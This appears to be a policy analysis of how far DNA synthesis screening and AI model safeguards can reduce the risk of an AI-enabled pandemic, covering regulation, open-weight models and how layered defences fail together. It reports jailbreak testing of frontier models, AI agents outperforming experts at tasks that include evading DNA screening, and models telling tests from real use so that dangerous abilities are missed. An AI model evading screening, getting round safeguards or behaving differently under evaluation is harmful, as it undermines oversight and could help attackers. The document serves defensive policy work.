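Supporters of screening think few attackers could avoid ordering synthetic DNA. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, claims that almost every route to an engineered pandemic depends on synthetic nucleic acids. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, is less sure. She points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without having it made from scratch (王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*). Screening can't stop attackers who don't need to order synthetic DNA. If they made up one attacker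 in five, perfect screening would still leave a fifth of the risk.

### What happens to an order

Recent standards in several countries share the same main steps, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. A supplier should confirm every customer's identity and look more closely when an order contains a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA or RNA that could help someone build a dangerous agent.

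Software makes the first comparison by cutting the order into overlapping stretches and searching databases of known pathogens and toxins for similar sequences. Under the 2024 US framework, each stretch was 200 nucleotides long, according to guidance for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). Suppliers could exempt a sequence that matched a listed organism but posed no known risk. Dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so these exemptions avoid a lot of unnecessary work.

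A match doesn't prove bad intent, because people who develop vaccines and tests need DNA from dangerous pathogens. The supplier's staff look at the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the order. They may also need to know where the DNA will end up. Under American government guidance, suppliers should verify each recipient of a sequence of concern, and everyone involved should keep records of transfers, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

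Checking the customer is often harder than checking the sequence. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that watchlists differ between countries, and that an attacker may pose as a researcher or be one. A government could license every buyer instead, but that would severely restrict the market.

If doubts remain, the supplier refuses the order and should report it, because a refused customer can try another company. A report gives the police a chance to find out who placed the order, so it can deter people whom a refusal would only delay.

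### Misses and false alarms

Screening can miss hazards that aren't on the list a supplier checks orders against. CSIS counts 63 agents and toxins on the main American list, or about 150 once export controls, which apply to foreign orders, are included. A supplier that checks only these would approve an order for any dangerous organism not listed. Most software also looks for sequences similar to known hazards, so it can miss molecules that AI design tools have produced to do the same job with a rather different sequence.

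Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft, measured this weakness in a 2025 *Science* study. Before an update, screening tools missed many of the hazards that AI had redesigned. Afterwards, they caught about 97% of those that the researchers judged most likely to work. This is an encouraging sign that developers can repair screening software quickly, but the study tested only the software. A supplier will catch fewer hazards if it doesn't install the update or if its staff approve flagged orders without proper review.

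The repair may also need to be repeated. Chan and colleagues report that every AI agent in one set of tests beat the median human expert at tasks that included evading screening. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on screening, has changed its plans because of the problem. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) expect better software to meet the threat, but accept that screening could one day become "less robust than we previously hoped".

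Screening could instead judge sequences by what they do rather than what they resemble. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, think this approach would stay useful longer than a fixed list. They note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has spent several years developing tests of what screening tools can detect. The American framework was due to move towards function-based screening on 13 October 2026. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reports that eleven days before that date the government still hadn't issued the guidance suppliers needed.

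More sensitive software also raises more false alarms. Suppose a supplier receives a million orders a year, one of them from an attacker, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have to review about 10,000 harmless orders to find the dangerous one. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about two full-time staff, which a large company could afford. Keeping reviewers attentive is harder, because someone who has cleared thousands of harmless orders will expect the next one to be harmless too. Checking shorter stretches of DNA is likely to make this worse by raising more false alarms, since unrelated organisms are more likely to share a short stretch than a long one.

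### Orders that nobody checks

By 2024, major suppliers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently, according to Mehta and Hopkins. Many of the large companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls this "largely an honor system". In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he writes that companies are tempted to skip screening because it costs money and delays orders, and a company that skips it may win the customer.

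IFP estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers must screen orders before the risk falls meaningfully. Sentinel Bio wants to exceed that share by 2030, and also wants 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught the order, screening would stop 72% of first attempts by attackers who chose a supplier at random. It would offer little protection against attackers who knew which suppliers didn't screen.

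For this reason Sentinel Bio also wants attackers to remain unsure which suppliers would let an order through. Certification conflicts with that aim, because laboratories have to know which suppliers hold a certificate, and anyone who can find that out can also tell which don't. Full coverage would remove the conflict, so covering the last 20% of suppliers may be worth more than their market share suggests.

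National rules leave gaps for the same reason. Mehta and Hopkins put the American share of world purchases of synthetic DNA at 30% to 40%. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) puts the American share of the world market at 55%. The figures may measure different things, since a country can sell more DNA than it buys. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders, because foreign companies would have to screen to sell to American customers. However, a foreign company could screen only its American orders.

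Some laboratories can make short pieces of DNA or RNA themselves with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser, so no outside company sees the sequence unless the machine sends it to one. Manufacturers can build screening into these machines, and the new American policy requires it for those that federally funded laboratories buy. But Gronvall told *Science* that many machines are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them but doesn't require it. As far as Sentinel Bio can tell, nobody works full-time on making benchtop machines secure.

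### Which rules are binding

Until recently, the main binding rules were export controls. More than 50 countries have them, according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*. They penalize suppliers for sending dangerous sequences abroad without a licence, but don't cover domestic sales.

The United States has gone further through its research funding. On 29 April 2024 the White House released a framework requiring researchers with federal life-science grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The first stage was due to start in April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, and the second, with checks on stretches of 50 nucleotides, in October 2026. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to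 revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which must check orders of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified. Suppliers must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years, and the screening services must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Researchers who break the rule can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

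The policy's weakness is that it applies only to federally funded research. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and an attacker can pay with private money. The policy would then lead to screening of the attacker's order only if the supplier screens all its customers. NTI says nothing requires this, although the policy encourages it. Esvelt told *Science* he hopes companies will do so anyway. He also thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a gap, but he expects the policy to make misuse harder. The bioengineer Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

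Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap for private customers. The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. The bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version early in its term.

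The position elsewhere varies widely. This table includes the American rules for comparison.

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Funded researchers must use certified suppliers | Yes, in stages to October 2027 |
| United States, private buyers | Two bills in Congress | No |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and customers since October 2024 | No |
| European Union | Proposed law for every company that makes or sells nucleic acids there | Not yet, adoption expected in 2027 |
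| New Zealand | Bill stalled over rules on genetically modified organisms | No |
| China | No national screening policy, though some large suppliers follow the industry protocol | No |

The European proposal is the broadest of these. It dates from December 2025 and would let governments fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide annual revenue, according to Mehta and Hopkins. In China, BGI and Tsingke Biotech have joined the industry consortium and declared that they screen orders, but no national rule requires them to continue.

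Many of the companies that an American screening law would regulate are asking for one, which is unusual. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 leaders of DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The manufacturers may be acting partly out of self-interest, since a law would remove the advantage of rivals that skip the checks. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also favour large companies over small ones. AEI finds that worry largely unpersuasive because the market is competitive and cheap screening tools exist.

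The 2025 survey's forecast of a 0.4% yearly risk assumed that the major economies would have screening laws. No law in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or China yet requires every supplier to screen orders.

### How many attackers a mandate would stop

A screening mandate can stop only people who would otherwise have obtained the materials. In survey results that Righetti uses, the median expert thought only about 10% of science graduates could obtain them even if no law required screening. At that rate, if 1,000 graduates tried, a mandate could stop at most 100. If the true share were 60%, it could stop up to 600.

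The 100 who succeed would probably also be harder to stop than the 900 who fail. They would include people with a university address or a convincing company, who are the most likely to pass a customer check. The others may fail partly because suppliers already screen voluntarily. A mandate would make that screening more dependable, but the failures that voluntary screening already causes would not be an effect of the mandate.

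The 26% success rate for graduates in Righetti's model covers only people who have already managed the laboratory work, so it doesn't contradict the 10%.

A cluster of experts put the share who could obtain the materials far higher than the median. In their view, current screening stops few people, and a law that made it effective would achieve much more. Specialists dispute what tests of real suppliers show. In the best-known test, in 2023, a group that included Esvelt ordered pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 of them shipped. Critics in the industry replied that the orders came in the name of a genuine biosecurity organisation, so a supplier could have checked the customer and reasonably approved the sale. If they are right, the test is weak evidence of how suppliers would treat a stranger with no institution. It is still worrying that so many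 companies shipped, since an attacker may also have a respectable employer.

Which attackers screening stops matters as much as how many it stops. Suppose, for illustration, that better screening stopped 70% of the graduates and other adults who would otherwise have got through, but only 20% of the biologists with doctorates, because many of them have the backing of a real laboratory. On Righetti's central values, the yearly risk without help from AI would fall by about a third, or 0.05 percentage points. In his main AI scenario, where people with less training contribute most of the risk, it would fall by about 60%, or nearly 0.7 points.

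AI could also weaken screening. In Righetti's main scenario, AI helps with planning, including how to get around defences like screening. If AI made novices as hard to stop as the biologists, so that screening caught only 20% of everyone, the reduction in that scenario would shrink from nearly 0.7 points to about 0.2.

### What would show that a mandate works

Sending suppliers unannounced test orders and recording what they do would give better evidence of how well screening works than years without a pandemic, which would prove almost nothing. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research group, planned such tests for 2024 and 2025. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a design that varies both the customer and the riskiness of the sequence. Because trustworthy and untrustworthy customers would place the same order, the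 tests could help resolve the argument over the 2023 test.

To measure the effect of a law, testers would need to send such orders before and after it took effect, and include suppliers the law doesn't cover. If certified suppliers improved by October 2027 and the others didn't, the policy would be the most likely cause. If both groups improved, the policy might have spread good practice, as Esvelt hopes, or screening might have been improving everywhere anyway. The sample would also have to be fairly large. If 36 of 40 suppliers refused a dangerous order, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 76% to 97%, too wide to show whether the industry had met Sentinel Bio's 90% target.

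The tests should also count legitimate orders that suppliers delay or refuse, because a supplier could otherwise pass every test by turning away anyone unfamiliar. Investigators would also want to know whether a customer refused by one supplier then gets the order filled by another. A single supplier can't see this, but federal authorities might if many suppliers send them flagged orders in a standard form, as planned under the new policy.

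NIST is supposed to do much of the testing under that policy, probing both the screening software and the suppliers instead of relying on the suppliers' own declarations. It must also write the standards and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. The policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time with no certainty of getting the money.

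## How much safeguards on AI models can prevent

Safeguards on AI models can act weeks or months before an attacker's order reaches a DNA supplier, while the attacker is still choosing a method or trying to work out why an experiment failed. In Righetti's model, safeguards lower the share of people able to make a virus and perhaps the share who try. But they work only on people who need an AI model's help and can't get equally good help from a model without safeguards.

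### What the measures do

Developers can intervene at several points, from the choice of training data to checks on each user.

| Measure | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of hazardous data | Keeps the model from learning dangerous material | Can also remove what vaccine researchers need |
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | Leaves the knowledge in the model |
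| Filters on inputs and outputs | Block dangerous questions and answers | Miss some, and block harmless science |
| Account monitoring | Looks for suspicious patterns over time | Struggles to tell misuse from research |
| Verified access | Reserves the strongest help for biologists the developer has checked | Can admit an impostor or a malicious scientist |
| Security of model weights | Stops outsiders from copying the model | A single theft defeats most of the other measures |

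The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, reviewed most of these safeguards in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025). It found that every member company's safety framework mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, but only some mentioned data removal.

In refusal training, developers show a model examples of requests it should decline, or reward it for answers that people prefer. This changes how the model responds more than what it knows, so a jailbreak can still extract that knowledge. Developers have also tried to delete knowledge after training, but the Frontier Model Forum reports that others can often restore it with modest effort. Another proposal is to teach the model plausible but false instructions so that an attacker's work fails, but this could also mislead honest researchers.

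Filters use a smaller AI system, called a classifier, instead of relying on the model's own judgement. The classifier reads the conversation and steps in when the conversation reaches a protected subject. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the classifier redirected almost every biology question to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many false alarms because dangerous and useful work can look the same. For example, scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

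In August Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but did not publish how often it misses them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reduction came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more permissive one. A blocked user still gets an answer from the weaker model unless that model also refuses, so the classifier may remove only the extra help Fable 5 would have given.

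Monitoring can detect someone who repeatedly returns to dangerous subjects over time, even if no single question would trigger a filter, but the developer has to keep records of what people ask. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, which business customers disliked. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible customers can use the successor model with no retention until Anthropic finishes a system that stores the records on the customers' own servers.

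Verified access is meant to let biologists use the capabilities that the filters block. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, both released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic worked with the US government to set up its programme for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants by the release.

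Vetting can't rule out malice, since the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters apparently worked in an army laboratory. But biologists with doctorates account for only about 12% of the risk AI adds, on Righetti's central values. If all of them had full access and safeguards stopped everyone else, about 88% of the added risk would disappear. Admitting people who only claim to be biologists may be a more worrying failure.

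Safeguards depend on keeping a model's weights secure, because a thief could run the model privately without filters or monitoring. A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts and can then release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards.

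### How well they hold

The most useful independent tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tries to break safeguards before attackers do. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. A universal jailbreak gets round a model's rules on a wide range of dangerous requests rather than just one.

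The safeguards were improving quickly, however. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly 40-fold. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, describes what is probably the same result as a rise from 10 minutes to seven hours in six months. Biological safeguards took about five hours to break, compared with 10 minutes for safeguards against other harmful content, so developers seem to have focused on the greatest potential harms.

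Davies found that a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how hard it was to break. AISI attributes most of the difference between companies to how much work they put into their defences. A company with weak safeguards could therefore improve them without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. In biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI also found dozens of vulnerabilities, which gave the developers a chance to repair them.

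Developers' own results are similarly mixed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that filters cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. When the company invited the public to attack a version that guarded information about chemical weapons, four people got through every level. Most of Zhang and colleagues' novices easily got sensitive information from models released in 2025, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the 4.4% figure. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the filters of the time as blocking a "narrow class" of information, and much of what the study asked about probably fell outside it.

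The strongest results from 2026 concern cybersecurity. Anthropic, two governments and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Three weeks after the launch, *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak and that US government researchers considered the safeguards extremely strong. But these statements mostly concern hacking requests, and the safeguard tests Anthropic described for Fable 5.1 in September were also about hacking. The biology filters may be just as good, but the published evidence doesn't show that.

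In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic predicts that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks for its models. The company aims to make finding them require a lot of resources and to shut down successful attacks quickly.

### What a harder jailbreak prevents

Testers usually measure how long an expert takes to defeat a safeguard, but estimating how much the safeguard reduces risk requires knowing what share of attackers it would stop.

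Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort doubles. By that rough estimate, if an attack takes 160 hours of work, about a month, and a jailbreak adds seven hours, only about 4% of attackers would give up because of the extra time.

The real effect could be much larger, because AISI's testers are specialists and many novices might never find a way through. Someone who spends days trying also gives the developer more chances to notice. But a novice who can copy a published technique doesn't need the specialist's skill. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks therefore considers how easily other people could find and use a technique, as well as how much help it unlocks and for how many tasks.

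Safeguards also depend on the developer knowing when a model needs them. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability and release the model with weaker protection than it needs.

### The problem of open-weight models

Most of these measures need a developer between the model and the user, which open-weight models don't have. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and AISI reports less progress in defending them.

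Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months. The gap in biology could be longer or shorter than the gap in general ability. But if the same lag applied in 2025, open models would have matched OpenAI's o3 by about August of that year. Safeguards on o3 and its contemporaries would then do little to stop an attacker willing to use an open model of the same ability.

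This weakens the 2025 survey's forecast of a 0.4% yearly risk, which assumed that the most capable models had closed weights. With a four-month lag, that condition could hold and still offer little protection, because an open model a few months older might already be good enough to help half of non-experts make a virus. For the forecast to apply, every model that capable would have to stay closed, and no government has a rule that ensures this.

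The Frontier Model Forum accepts that safeguards on proprietary models "may eventually become obsolete" if other developers train similar models without them, so it wants developers to support measures outside the model as well. Safeguards that delay misuse by only a few months still have some value.

### Can missing knowledge protect an open model?

A developer can't supervise a model once people have downloaded it, but can control what the model learns before release. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), including researchers from AISI and the nonprofit EleutherAI, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text relevant to biological threats removed. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that material, with no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power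 needed for training.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of further training on hazardous text, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after training could withstand.

But a filtered model could still use hazardous information that someone supplied. A skilled attacker could probably supply it, but a novice might not know what to look for or might choose badly, as many participants in Active Site's trial did when they planned their DNA assembly. Data filtering may therefore protect best against people with the least training, who contribute most of the added risk in Righetti's AI scenario.

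It is unclear whether the result would hold for the most capable open models. O'Brien and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters, while the largest open models have hundreds of billions or more. A larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless material, a possibility the Frontier Model Forum also raises. Filtering does nothing about models people have already downloaded, and a developer who doesn't care about biological risk can skip it. Filtering is the most promising safeguard so far for open models, but it would achieve much more if every leading developer of open models adopted it.

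### The case for openness

Open models help safety research because scientists can examine and modify them without a company's permission. Much of the research on tampering is done this way. A laboratory developing vaccines can also use an open model for work that Fable 5 would route to a weaker model. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) also cites Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's argument that open models make AI more transparent, safer and fairer.

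Openness also limits the power of a few companies and governments. At its release, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for every customer in the world for more than two weeks because of an order from the US government. A public health agency in another country could reasonably want a model that no company or government can withdraw.

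The strongest objection to restricting open models is that their marginal risk, the risk they add to what already exists, is unproven. Rivera cites reports that expect open models to add little risk beyond that of closed models in the near to medium term. Active Site's trial gives these reports some support, since an open model might not have helped the trial's novices any more than the leading models did. Once one open model is available, a second of the same ability also adds almost no risk.

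This argument gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic believes that Fable 5 without safeguards could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable elsewhere. If that is right, the first open model with the same ability in biology would add a substantial risk that nobody could later undo. A GovAI report that Rivera discusses argues that developers could get the benefits of openness in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages. Staged release would give outside researchers access but do less for people who don't want to depend on the developer.

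The case for openness is therefore good for models that give attackers little help, but much weaker for the first model that gives them a lot. Nobody has a quick and reliable way to tell the two apart.

### Biological design tools

*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats biological AI tools and biological data as separate governance problems from general-purpose models. One reason is that chatbot users often reveal something about why they are asking, whereas a design tool might receive only a protein structure and return a sequence, which makes it hard to say what a dangerous output would look like. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that refusal training and automated monitoring existed only in theory for these tools, but that data filtering was becoming more common.

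Many of the tools come from university groups that publish their work openly. A developer could instead keep the model on its own servers, check who uses it and record what they do. Rivera thinks academic groups couldn't afford this and that the restrictions would stop other scientists from improving the tools. Developers also don't know which tools to restrict, or for whom, because security experts haven't told them clearly enough what to guard against. Rivera concludes that this kind of access control is probably wrong for current tools but may suit more powerful ones, and suggests that American national laboratories could run those.

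By April 2025, 186 people had signed commitments on the responsible use of AI in protein design. Some protein designers would rather put the main safeguard at DNA synthesis. They argue that a design harms nobody until someone makes the molecule, and that most designs fail when scientists test them. Rivera agrees that screening DNA synthesis is essential but expects better design tools to need fewer tests, and points out that stopping a dangerous design is safer than waiting for someone to build it.

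The testing obstacle already shows signs of shrinking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 access to open-source tools and asked it to design proteins that attach to 12 medically useful targets. Nearly half of its designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. Such proteins are much simpler than a working virus, so the result is weak evidence of how close AI is to designing a dangerous virus. But it shows that a general model can make open tools more useful. Safeguards on the general model could therefore stop some novices from misusing tools that have no safeguards themselves, though specialists can run those tools without the model.

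Filtering also looks less promising here than for language models. Rivera considers it much less effective than controlling access to the most sensitive data, especially for tools with open weights, which users can modify themselves. But strict data controls also make useful tools harder to build, since these tools need a lot of biological data, which is already scarce. Rivera therefore proposes building shared, high-quality databases and restricting only the riskiest parts.

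Rules based on computing power can easily miss biological design tools, because a small model trained on detailed biological data may be more dangerous than a much larger general one. Rivera wants governments to define worrying abilities and test for them, which is harder than measuring computing power.

Britain is trying to bring the two kinds of model together. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reported in November 2026 that the government had set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans to offer trusted access to both its Gemini models and its specialised scientific ones. The lab should make access safer for legitimate researchers, but it has no control over tools that are already public.

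### Which duties bind developers

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks. Anthropic reviewed leading developers' frameworks that year and found that every one mentioned biological risk. Most of these commitments were voluntary, and the laws that now apply vary a lot in what they require.

| Rule | Binding in December 2026? | Does it touch biological risk? |
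|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, for the most capable general models |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, through published plans and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mostly from January 2027 | Yes, in a similar way |
| White House accord | No | Only if companies apply it to that risk |
| US directive of June 2026 | No, revoked | No, the concern was hacking |

The EU has the strongest powers. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the legal category for the most capable ones, must assess and reduce biological risk. A voluntary code explains how, and the European Commission also uses it to judge companies that haven't signed. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Recalling an open-weight model wouldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded. These rules don't cover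 most specialised design tools, because they aren't general-purpose models.

The law also leaves developers a lot of freedom in how they test. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that companies use different methods and reporting formats, so regulators can't easily compare their evaluations. Companies have mostly tested the public version of a model, and have less consistently tested trusted access, where some safeguards are weaker. GovAI wants companies to report how well their safeguards resist biological misuse and to say in advance what they will do when a model reaches a given level of ability.

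California's law has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with biological weapons, and to report serious safety incidents. But developers write their own plans, and the law doesn't set a minimum strength for safeguards. New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, although developers have had to register since November 2026. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI.

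Six technology companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes its main terms as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could examine biological safeguards, but no company faces a legal penalty for ignoring the accord.

The June directive was the most forceful of these measures while it lasted. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut everyone out because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government acted after learning of a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It revoked the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The episode showed that a government can cut off a closed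 model within hours, which it can't do with an open one, but the directive didn't create a lasting duty to prevent biological misuse.

It also didn't settle when the US government will intervene. That month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers after a government request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the arrangements "ad hoc". In a survey that closed just before the directive, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the directive didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

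A federal law could make the rules more predictable. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The model would have to pose a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The draft is one of several competing proposals in Congress and would override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting.

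## Why effective measures still leave risk

Even a law that every AI developer obeyed would leave some risk of an AI-enabled pandemic. Some attackers would never use the models it covered, and others would get past the safeguards or look for help elsewhere after a refusal. These gaps compound, so a measure that does well in tests may prevent only half of the attacks it targets. The percentages below are illustrative unless a source is given.

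### What one measure prevents

A simple formula gives the share of attacks that a single measure prevents:

*reduction = coverage × detection × (1 − displacement)*

A measure's effect depends on the share of attackers who encounter it (coverage), the share of those it stops (detection), and the share of stopped attackers who succeed anyway by switching to another supplier, model or method (displacement). Suppose these are 80%, 90% and 30%. Of 1,000 people who would otherwise have caused an epidemic, 800 encounter the measure and it stops 720, but 216 of those succeed another way. The measure prevents 504 epidemics, a reduction of about 50%.

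Detection is the easiest of the three to test, but in this example improving it would help least. Raising detection from 90% to 99% would increase the reduction to 55%. The reduction would rise to 63% if coverage were extended to everyone, or to 65% if displacement were lowered to 10%.

Coverage also affects displacement. If a fifth of suppliers don't screen, a refused customer can go to one of those, but if all suppliers screen, the customer needs a different method. If full coverage also cut displacement from 30% to 10%, the reduction would rise from 50% to 81%. AI developers recognise the same problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's view that its own framework will reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

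A measure can cover a much smaller share of attackers than of the market. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, but half of attackers know which ones don't and go to them. Only 40% of attackers then face screening, and the reduction falls to about 25%.

People can also get past a check by trying repeatedly. A check that stops 90% of single attempts would let through about 41% of people who tried five times, if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. A refusal can prevent further attempts if it leads to a police report. The 41% figure also leaves out people who never try because they expect to fail, so it understates the effect of a measure that deters them.

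### When two measures fail together

A second measure helps most when it stops attackers the first one missed. Two measures that each stop half of all attackers leave a quarter of the risk if they fail independently. If the same attackers get past both, half of the risk remains, the same as with one measure alone.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." The usual estimate of what gets past every layer multiplies the shares that each one misses, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much this assumption matters. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed together, the failure rate would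 still be 10%, ten times that of a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time. Dung and Mai were discussing techniques for making AI systems behave safely, but the same arithmetic applies to safeguards against pandemics.

Most real measures fall somewhere in between. If each of two measures misses a share *m* of attackers, and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, then:

*share who get past both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)*

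The correlation is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when the same people get past both measures. At a correlation of 0.3, two measures that each miss half of attackers together miss 32.5% instead of 25%. Two measures that each miss 10% together miss 3.7% instead of 1%. A shared weakness therefore raises the combined miss rate proportionally more for good measures than for mediocre ones.

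Passing one check can be correlated with passing the other even if the checks themselves are unrelated. Suppose half of attackers are skilled and have an 80% chance of getting past any check, while the other half have a 20% chance. Each check on its own stops half of all attackers, but 34% get past both, rather than 25%, because most of those who pass the first are skilled.

Software engineers have tested the assumption of independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and test software, describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found the same pattern in code from 12 AI models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved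 reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. Neither result concerns biosecurity, but both are reasons to doubt that two filters or two screening tools will miss different things just because different companies made them.

The most obvious reason several measures against AI-enabled pandemics could fail together is that the attacker holds a trusted position. Someone with a university post can use the same credentials to pass a DNA supplier's customer check and an AI developer's vetting. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, which appear to be separate layers of protection.

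Two measures may also depend on the same information. If a developer's filters and a supplier's software both use the same list of dangerous organisms, both will miss an organism that isn't on it. Chan and colleagues find that screening has several weaknesses because it relies on similarity to known hazards, so a second tool that works the same way would add little.

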